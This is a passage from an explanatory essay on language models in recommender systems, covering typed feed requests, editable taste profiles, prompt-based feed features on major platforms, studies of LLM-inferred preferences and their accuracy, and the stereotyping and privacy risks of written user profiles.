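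The participants were volunteers, all but one of them academics, and there was no comparison group. The study therefore shows what motivated people do with such a tool. Even some of them wanted less work, including one who wanted more control but also "to continue to be lazy". Bonsai would also be expensive to run on a large platform, because a language model reads every candidate post. El Malki and colleagues suggest computing embeddings in advance, as CTRL-Rec does.

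### Profiles that users can read and edit

Users can tell the system what to show them, and an editable profile also lets them see and correct what the system has inferred about them. If a woman buys a rattle for a friend's baby and her profile then lists "parenting", she can delete that entry instead of dismissing baby clothes one at a time.

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, propose that recommenders keep a profile of this kind and a record of what the user has recently seen. The record helps with requests about the whole feed, such as one for half comedies and half documentaries. CTRL-Rec can't fulfil that request because it scores each item separately. A system with a record that the last ten items were comedies could show documentaries next.

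Language models can write a readable profile of someone's tastes from their behaviour, without asking them anything. Editing a profile helps only if the system ranks by it. A platform could show users a profile while still ranking by thousands of numbers learned from clicks. Deleting "parenting" from the profile would then change little unless the platform also passed the correction to the ranking model.

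### What the large platforms offer

Meta has gone furthest in letting requests change its main feeds. On Threads, its text-based network, users can ask for more or less of something by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo". According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), the request lasts three days, and others can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a list of the topics that shape a user's recommendations, which the user can change by typing. Instagram labels some posts with the topic that led it to recommend them, so people can see an edit take effect. Facebook began letting users customize Feed and Reels with written prompts in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026).

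In a YouTube test, users can type a prompt, such as one for short guided meditations after work, and get a separate feed on the home page. Social Media Today reports that they can now keep up to eight of these feeds. YouTube warns that videos watched there may influence the main recommendations, so a request can also affect the main feed indirectly, through what the user watches.

X's custom timelines let paying users choose from more than 75 topics, which its AI model Grok then personalises (MacRumors, *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users*, 2026). This is closer to the old topic lists than to a request in the user's own words. Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026) shows a prototype with a text box where someone has typed "More funny content, less politics".

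Bluesky's Attie builds feeds from plain-language descriptions and was invitation-only at launch, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026). Spotify's Prompted Playlist makes a playlist from a description and can refresh it daily or weekly, according to Spotify. Spotify also has an editable Taste Profile, which shows listeners a summary of their habits with a box marked "Tell us more", according to Dataconomy.

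| Platform | Feature | What the user can change | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads | Dear Algo | The main feed, for three days | February 2026 |
| Instagram | Your Algorithm | Reels, later Explore and the main feed | December 2025 |
| Facebook | Written prompts | The main feed and Reels | October 2026 |
| YouTube | Custom feed | A separate feed | Test began November 2025 |
| X | Custom timelines | Separate timelines, by topic | April 2026 |
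| Bluesky | Attie | A separate feed | March 2026 |
| Spotify | Prompted Playlist | A playlist | December 2025 |
| Spotify | Taste Profile | Recommendations | March 2026 |

There is much less evidence about whether these features work. Meta, Instagram and YouTube describe theirs without giving figures for use or satisfaction. Social Media Today predicts that most people won't use Instagram's, based on experience with earlier settings but no data. Platformer's *How a new AI tool fixed my single biggest problem with Spotify* is an enthusiastic review by one columnist. The headline of MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app* describes Bluesky's users as "not keen" on Attie. YouTube says it is monitoring how custom feeds affect views, watch time and revenue. Those measures would show whether the feature is good for business, but not whether it gives people what they want. If someone asked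 for ten minutes of meditation and then went to bed, their watch time would be low even if they were satisfied.

### Incomplete, outdated and suggested requests

People state only a small part of what they want. "More funny content, less politics" doesn't specify how to treat a joke about a politician, or which of a million funny videos to show first. Some requests depend on the viewing history they are meant to correct. One of YouTube's example requests, quoted in heise online's *YouTube*, is for something different from the user's normal feed, so the system has to know what that user normally sees. Carroll and colleagues keep the base score for this reason, and several of Bonsai's users wanted a similar mix of requests and learning from behaviour.

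Requests also need to last for different lengths of time. Three days is about right for avoiding news of a television series until the weekend, but too short for someone who has given up drinking and never wants to see another cocktail video. They would have to repeat the request in public twice a week. Keeping every request for ever would be no better, since the cook who asked for broth recipes in January may be sick of them by March. A platform could ask how long a request should last, or check after a month whether it still applies, but each question adds to the effort that puts people off.

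If few people make requests, the default feed still determines what most users see. El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which a platform points to controls that hardly anyone uses and leaves its default ranking unchanged. A platform could still learn from the requests it receives to improve recommendations for people who never make one, as it does with survey answers. But people who write requests may want different things from people who don't, and the platform would have to correct for that.

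Systems that help people write requests can also influence what they ask for. Bonsai proposes sources and rules, YouTube offers suggested prompts, and Spotify's *You're in Control* describes a list of ideas for people who need help getting started. These suggestions save effort and can introduce people to things they wouldn't have thought of. But if the cook types "help me unwind" and the app asks whether he would prefer a calm kitchen or a thrilling cook-off, he might choose the cook-off even though he would never have asked for one.

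If the platform tested different suggestions and kept whichever led to the most viewing, it would be optimising for engagement again, and its records would now show the cook-off as something he had requested. To detect this, a platform could record the requests people typed themselves separately from those they accepted from a list, then ask them later which kind led to things they were glad to have watched.

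## Language models that infer what a user wants

Most people never type a request, so some researchers use language models to infer what users want from what they have already done and written. A model can summarise someone's behaviour in a profile, look for the reasons behind it in their comments and reviews, or judge which of their choices fit together.

Suppose the cook searches for a broth lesson on Saturday and watches it to the end. On three nights that week he also watches clips of shouting chefs, and he comments "Let the poor kid learn" under one of them. Each method would infer something different from this history.

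### Profiles written from behaviour

A profile based only on the cook's viewing might read "Enjoys intense kitchens and strong personalities, especially late at night. Some interest in technique." That summarizes what he watched accurately, and a platform that relied on it would show him more videos of people shouting in kitchens.

Otero (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, tested how much such profiles capture. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, read the film ratings of 500 MovieLens members and wrote a description of each member's tastes, with instructions for judging new films. One profile mentions action, science fiction and drama from the 1980s to the 2000s, complex storylines and iconic characters, which would suit many people. It also lists "overly simplistic" films as a dislike, which is the model's guess because ratings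 don't come with reasons.

The same model then predicted ratings it hadn't seen, on a five-star scale. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.11 stars when it used only the profile, 0.62 when it used only the member's other ratings, and 0.91 when it used both. These profiles were therefore a poor substitute for the ratings, and adding them to the ratings made the predictions worse. A second test, on books, showed the same pattern.

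### Reasons in comments and reviews

A recommender could learn from the cook's comment, but not from his viewing, that he objects to the way the chef treats a beginner. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* that recommenders waste this kind of evidence. They describe a user who dislikes one horror film after another, complaining of too many jump scares and expressing a preference for psychological horror. A system that saw only the dislikes might stop recommending horror. Another user gives a phone four stars but complains about the battery, so the next phone recommended should have a good screen and a better battery.

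Zhang and colleagues look for four things in such text: what the user praises, what the user wants to avoid, facts about the user (such as being vegetarian), and general assessments of the item. They also propose measuring how often recommendations avoid features users said they dislike. The paper is a proposal, so it doesn't show how well this would work.

*Preference Discerning with LLM-Enhanced Generative Retrieval* (Paischer, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents Mender, a recommender system for shopping and games. A large model, Llama 3, reads the reviews a shopper has written so far, along with descriptions of the items, and writes five short statements of preference. A smaller model then reads one of these statements and up to 20 recent purchases, and predicts the next item. People who checked a sample of the statements judged about 75% of them correct.

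For Amazon beauty products, Mender's top ten suggestions included the shopper's next purchase 9.4% of the time, compared with 7.3% for the best competing model. On the games store Steam, the figures were 20.4% and 20.0%.

The test gave Mender help that a live system wouldn't have. For each prediction, the researchers supplied whichever of the five statements was closest in meaning to the item the shopper bought next. If one statement is about curly hair and another is about nail polish, choosing the second is a strong hint about the purchase, although the researchers argue that the choice reveals nothing because the model wrote all five statements from earlier reviews. Mender was less accurate when it received all five.

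Mender also had trouble with dislikes. In one test, the researchers gave it a statement that a shopper disliked something, and a positive version of the same statement. It passed if a particular item appeared in its top ten for the positive version but not for the negative one. The standard versions of Mender passed less than 2% of the time on every dataset. The test is also hard because the model has to find one item without seeing any purchases, and results improved when the researchers added dislikes to the training data. Still, the cook's comment is a complaint, and a system that recognized its subject but missed the dislike would show him more beginners in tears.

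### Choices that fit together

Park, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *More Than What Was Chosen*, start from a familiar doubt about revealed preference, which is that people's choices don't always show what they want. Someone who always watches romance and fantasy films may have watched an action film because they were sharing the account, watching with friends or responding to a promotion. The researchers therefore add "coherent preference", which favours items that fit logically with the user's earlier behaviour. They describe it as what people would probably choose if their behaviour were consistent and explainable.

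They built their training data from Amazon purchases, ratings and reviews:

1. They took a shopper's history and the next item the shopper bought.
2. They picked two other items at random that the shopper hadn't bought.
3. For each of the three items, they asked a language model, Gemma 3, to explain why the shopper would buy it and to score how well it fitted the history, from 1 (no connection) to 7.
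4. They labelled the unbought item with the higher score "hard rejected" and the other "easy rejected", and dropped cases where the two tied.

About 30% of real purchases scored so low that the researchers considered them logically unexplained. The hard rejected item scored higher than the real purchase in 32% to 40% of cases, depending on the product category.

The recommender learns to rank the purchase first, the hard rejected item second and the easy rejected item last. If c, h and e are its own scores for these three, training raises the value of:

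1/(1 + e^(−w₁(c−h)) + e^(−w₂(c−e))) × 1/(1 + e^(−w₃(h−e)))

(Only the e with an exponent is the mathematical constant.) The first fraction grows as the purchase rises relative to the other two items, and the second grows as the hard rejected item rises relative to the easy one. Each weight w is the estimated probability that the first item in the comparison fits the history better than the second. To get these probabilities, a small text model adjusts Gemma's scores and estimates how uncertain each one is.

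Suppose the cook has bought a stockpot and dried kelp, and then buys a football shirt for his nephew. The two random items are a ladle and a phone case. The shirt scores 2, the ladle 6 and the phone case 1, each with a standard deviation of 2, so w₁ is 0.08, w₂ is 0.64 and w₃ is 0.96. The system learns very little from his buying the shirt rather than the ladle, and much more from the ladle fitting his history better than the phone case does. If he had bought the ladle and the shirt had been the alternative, w₁ would have been 0.92.

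A low weight weakens the lesson that he preferred the shirt but never reverses it. The correction also seems mild in practice, because the weights in the paper's plots range only from about 0.47 to 0.60.

To test the system, the researchers had it pick the item that each shopper bought next from a list of 30:

| Product category | Coherent-preference system | Best competing model |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion | 9.5% | 8.4% |
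| Groceries | 6.9% | 6.6% |
| Industrial and scientific | 12.2% | 7.6% |
| Clothing, shoes and jewellery | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Health and household | 4.8% | 4.6% |

Random guessing would be right 3.3% of the time. In the health category, nine of the ten conventional recommenders did worse than that, so they were weak baselines. The system was generally less accurate without its adaptive weights, which is better evidence that they help.

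Park and colleagues also ran a live test at the Korean company SK Telecom, showing each customer one recommendation:

| System | Clicks | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Random item | 9.90% | 1.58% |
| Conventional model | 9.34% | 2.01% |
| Language model with explanations | 13.56% | 1.81% |
| Coherent-preference system with explanations | 15.03% | 2.60% |

The paper highlights a gain of 5.7 percentage points in clicks over the conventional model. The ordinary language model, which also explained its recommendations, gained 4.2 points without any training on coherence, so that training could explain only about 1.5 points. This comparison is rough because the ordinary language model ran for only about two weeks. The conventional model was also easy to beat, since it drew fewer clicks than random items did.

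### When the story is too tidy

An item can fit a plausible description of someone without being what they want. If the cook takes up football at 40, his first football shirt will look like noise, although it may matter more to him than another ladle. The system does at least keep his purchase in first place. Park and colleagues also report that 30% of its recommendations were less popular items that the user actually chose, compared with 25% for the ordinary language model, so the system doesn't seem to have narrowed what people saw.

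Judging coherence against past behaviour can remove one-off accidents from the data, but it makes anything a person does repeatedly look more like a real want. Bad habits are a bigger problem than accidents because they are often very consistent. If a man has watched shouting chefs three nights in a row, a fourth night fits the pattern perfectly, while a recording of rain might score 2 even though he is trying to get to sleep.

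Seven specialists in recommender systems scored about 400 of the explanations, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.71. This shows that the model and the specialists largely agree on what makes an explanation convincing. The specialists couldn't tell whether the explanations were true, because they weren't the shoppers.

Language models can also write a convincing explanation for recommending almost any item. In an example from *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025), a shopper has bought women's dresses and skirts. One system recommended a cardigan, another a pair of men's jeans, and a third a joke T-shirt about civil engineers. Each supported its choice with a fluent explanation based on the same purchases. The paper also shows Claude Opus 4.8 producing several different explanations for a single recommendation, and proposes judging explanations by whether they make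 later predictions more accurate. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) describes explanations that get the facts right but conflict with the user's tastes. For example, the app might correctly tell the cook that a chef trained in Tokyo, when the cook dislikes that chef's rudeness.

### Do the models' preferences make sense?

If a language model is going to stand in for a user's preferences, its answers should at least be consistent with each other. Upadhyay, in *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, tested four small open models on film recommendations against four rules from the theory of choice:

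| Rule | What it requires | How often the models broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If the dumplings beat the lesson and the lesson beats the ramen clip, the dumplings beat the ramen clip | 5–13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If the dumplings beat the lesson, adding a football clip to the list doesn't put the lesson ahead | 30–59% |
| Sen's alpha | The best item in a long list is still the best in any shorter list that includes it | 37–65% |
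| Sen's beta | If two items tie for best in a short list, then in a longer list either both are best or neither is | 4–6% |

The models were fairly consistent when comparing two films but much less consistent when choosing from a set. This matters because recommenders usually choose from sets. If a football clip can change which cooking video the model puts first, its choice depends partly on what else is on the list.

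People break these rules too, sometimes for good reasons. Erna, for example, takes an apple only if it isn't the last piece of fruit. A model might in principle be reproducing such a reason, but violations this frequent look more like sensitivity to the prompt's wording and contents. Larger models may do better. But passing the test wouldn't show that a model understands anyone, because a system that always recommended the longest film would obey all four rules.

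### Simulated users compared with real ones

A stricter test is to ask real people. *Do LLM-judges Align with Human Relevance in Cranfield-style Recommender Evaluation?* (Penha, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 51 MovieLens members, who had each looked at the details of at least 600 films they hadn't rated and said how interested they were in watching them. GPT-5 received up to 1,000 films from a member's history and predicted the member's interest in a sample of the unrated films.

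The researchers then compared pairs of films in which a member had some interest in one and none in the other. GPT-5 gave the right film the higher score 56% of the time, gave both the same score 26% of the time and got the order wrong 18% of the time. If it had broken the ties at random, it would have been right about 69% of the time. Adding up its scores on 11 criteria, such as mood and pacing, removed most of the ties, but the extra answers were wrong nearly as often as they were right.

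GPT-5 was much better at comparing whole recommenders. Penha and colleagues ranked 14 of them by its predictions, and about 93% of pairs were in the same order as in the ranking based on people's answers (a Kendall's tau of 0.87). The ranking from the usual test on old logs had a tau of only 0.33. Otero similarly found that predictions from written profiles were off by more than a star but ranked 31 recommenders almost exactly as the members' real ratings did.

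Simulated users can help engineers decide which recommender to try on live users, because random errors average out over thousands of predictions, but they are a weak guide to whether one person wants one film. The 51 members were also unusually easy to study because they had rated 1,425 films each on average, and GPT-5 was less accurate when it saw fewer of their ratings.

Spotify, where Penha and colleagues work, has used a similar judge to choose between podcast recommenders. In one comparison, the judge rated a model designed to rely less on popularity above its rival, while the test on old logs gave the rival a higher score. Twenty employees who compared the recommendations agreed with the judge's rating. They are a small and unusual group, but they gave their own opinions, which the log test doesn't include.

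### Better prose or new evidence

The main objection to inferring wants in this way is that it can be circular. If a language model writes a profile from clicks alone, the profile contains no evidence about the user that wasn't in the clicks. Information theory has a general result to this effect, the data-processing inequality:

I(W; P) ≤ I(W; H)

W is what the user wants, H is the history and P is the profile the model writes from it. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Summarising the history can lose information about what the user wants, as it did for Otero, but can't add any. The profile line "Enjoys intense kitchens" only restates a preference revealed by the user's behaviour.

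A language model knows a lot about people in general. It might guess that a man who looks up broth lessons on Saturday and watches shouting chefs at 1:30 in the morning would be happier with the lessons. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. But this guess is about people like him, and more of his clicks won't settle whether it is true of him.

Researchers often measure success by what users play or buy, even though these models are meant to look beyond such behavior. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a language model that learns to score new topics by how often people with similar histories played videos about them. Paischer and colleagues tested how well Mender predicted a user's next purchase. Park and colleagues tested their method the same way, although it assumes that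 some purchases are mistakes. A system that correctly ignored a mistaken purchase would lose points in their test.

New evidence of what the user wants can remove this circularity. The cook's comment is such evidence because he chose the words. The platform could also ask him whether he wants fewer clips like that one, or ask a week later which videos he was glad to have watched. The language model would then interpret what he has said and apply it to millions of videos, much as CTRL-Rec does with typed requests. The test by Penha and colleagues is also informative because it compares the model's guesses with people's own answers. They warn that the test would become circular if a recommender used the same language model that judged it.

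### Stereotypes and privacy

When a user's history is short or ambiguous, a language model fills the gaps with what is typical. If a user cooks with kelp, broth and dumplings, the model might infer that they are Japanese and start recommending news from Tokyo. Ordinary recommenders also generalise, but they do so from the behaviour of similar users on the platform, while a language model also draws on what people have written about a group.

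The best evidence of this concerns popularity rather than gender or ethnicity. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) warns that a model's reasoning about a user can reflect an item's popularity in its training text as well as the user's interests. Otero found signs of this on MovieLens. Using the model to fill in missing ratings made the evaluation favour popular films less, but the effect was consistent only when the model worked from a written profile. Otero attributes this to the fact that a list of famous titles prompts the model to rate other famous titles highly, while a description of tastes leaves those names out. The profiles made the bias worse when the catalogue contained only popular books.

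Paischer and colleagues acknowledge that written preferences could amplify social prejudices, but didn't measure whether they do. Penha and colleagues say that 51 people are probably too few to represent the range of users' tastes and backgrounds, so a good average result could hide poor results for some groups. A platform could check for this by comparing the profiles' accuracy across groups, but it would need to know which users belong to each group, and many would prefer not to say.

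*Unlocking the Potential of Large Language Models for Explainable Recommendations* (2023), an early test, found that language models did better than random guessing at inferring hidden details about users from the information they were given. These included the age, gender and occupation of MovieLens members. That is a low bar, but the models were much weaker than today's.

Deeper inference makes the privacy problem worse even when it is accurate. If someone reads about an illness for a month, an ordinary recommender turns their clicks into numbers that hardly anyone can interpret. A written profile could include the phrase "recently diagnosed with diabetes", which an employee, a hacker or a partner who shares the account could read. Zhang and colleagues want a vegetarian's remark in a restaurant review to influence grocery and recipe recommendations too. Many vegetarians would find that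 convenient, but the person wrote the remark for other diners, and a diet can also hint at someone's religion.

*A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (Raja, Vats and colleagues, 2025) lists possible protections, including collecting less data and personalising without keeping a lasting record. Letting users edit their profiles helps only if the edits last. If the woman who bought a rattle for a friend's baby deletes "parenting" from her profile, the model could infer it again from the same purchase a week later. To prevent that, the platform has to store her deletion as a statement of what she wants and give it priority over anything the model infers from her purchases.
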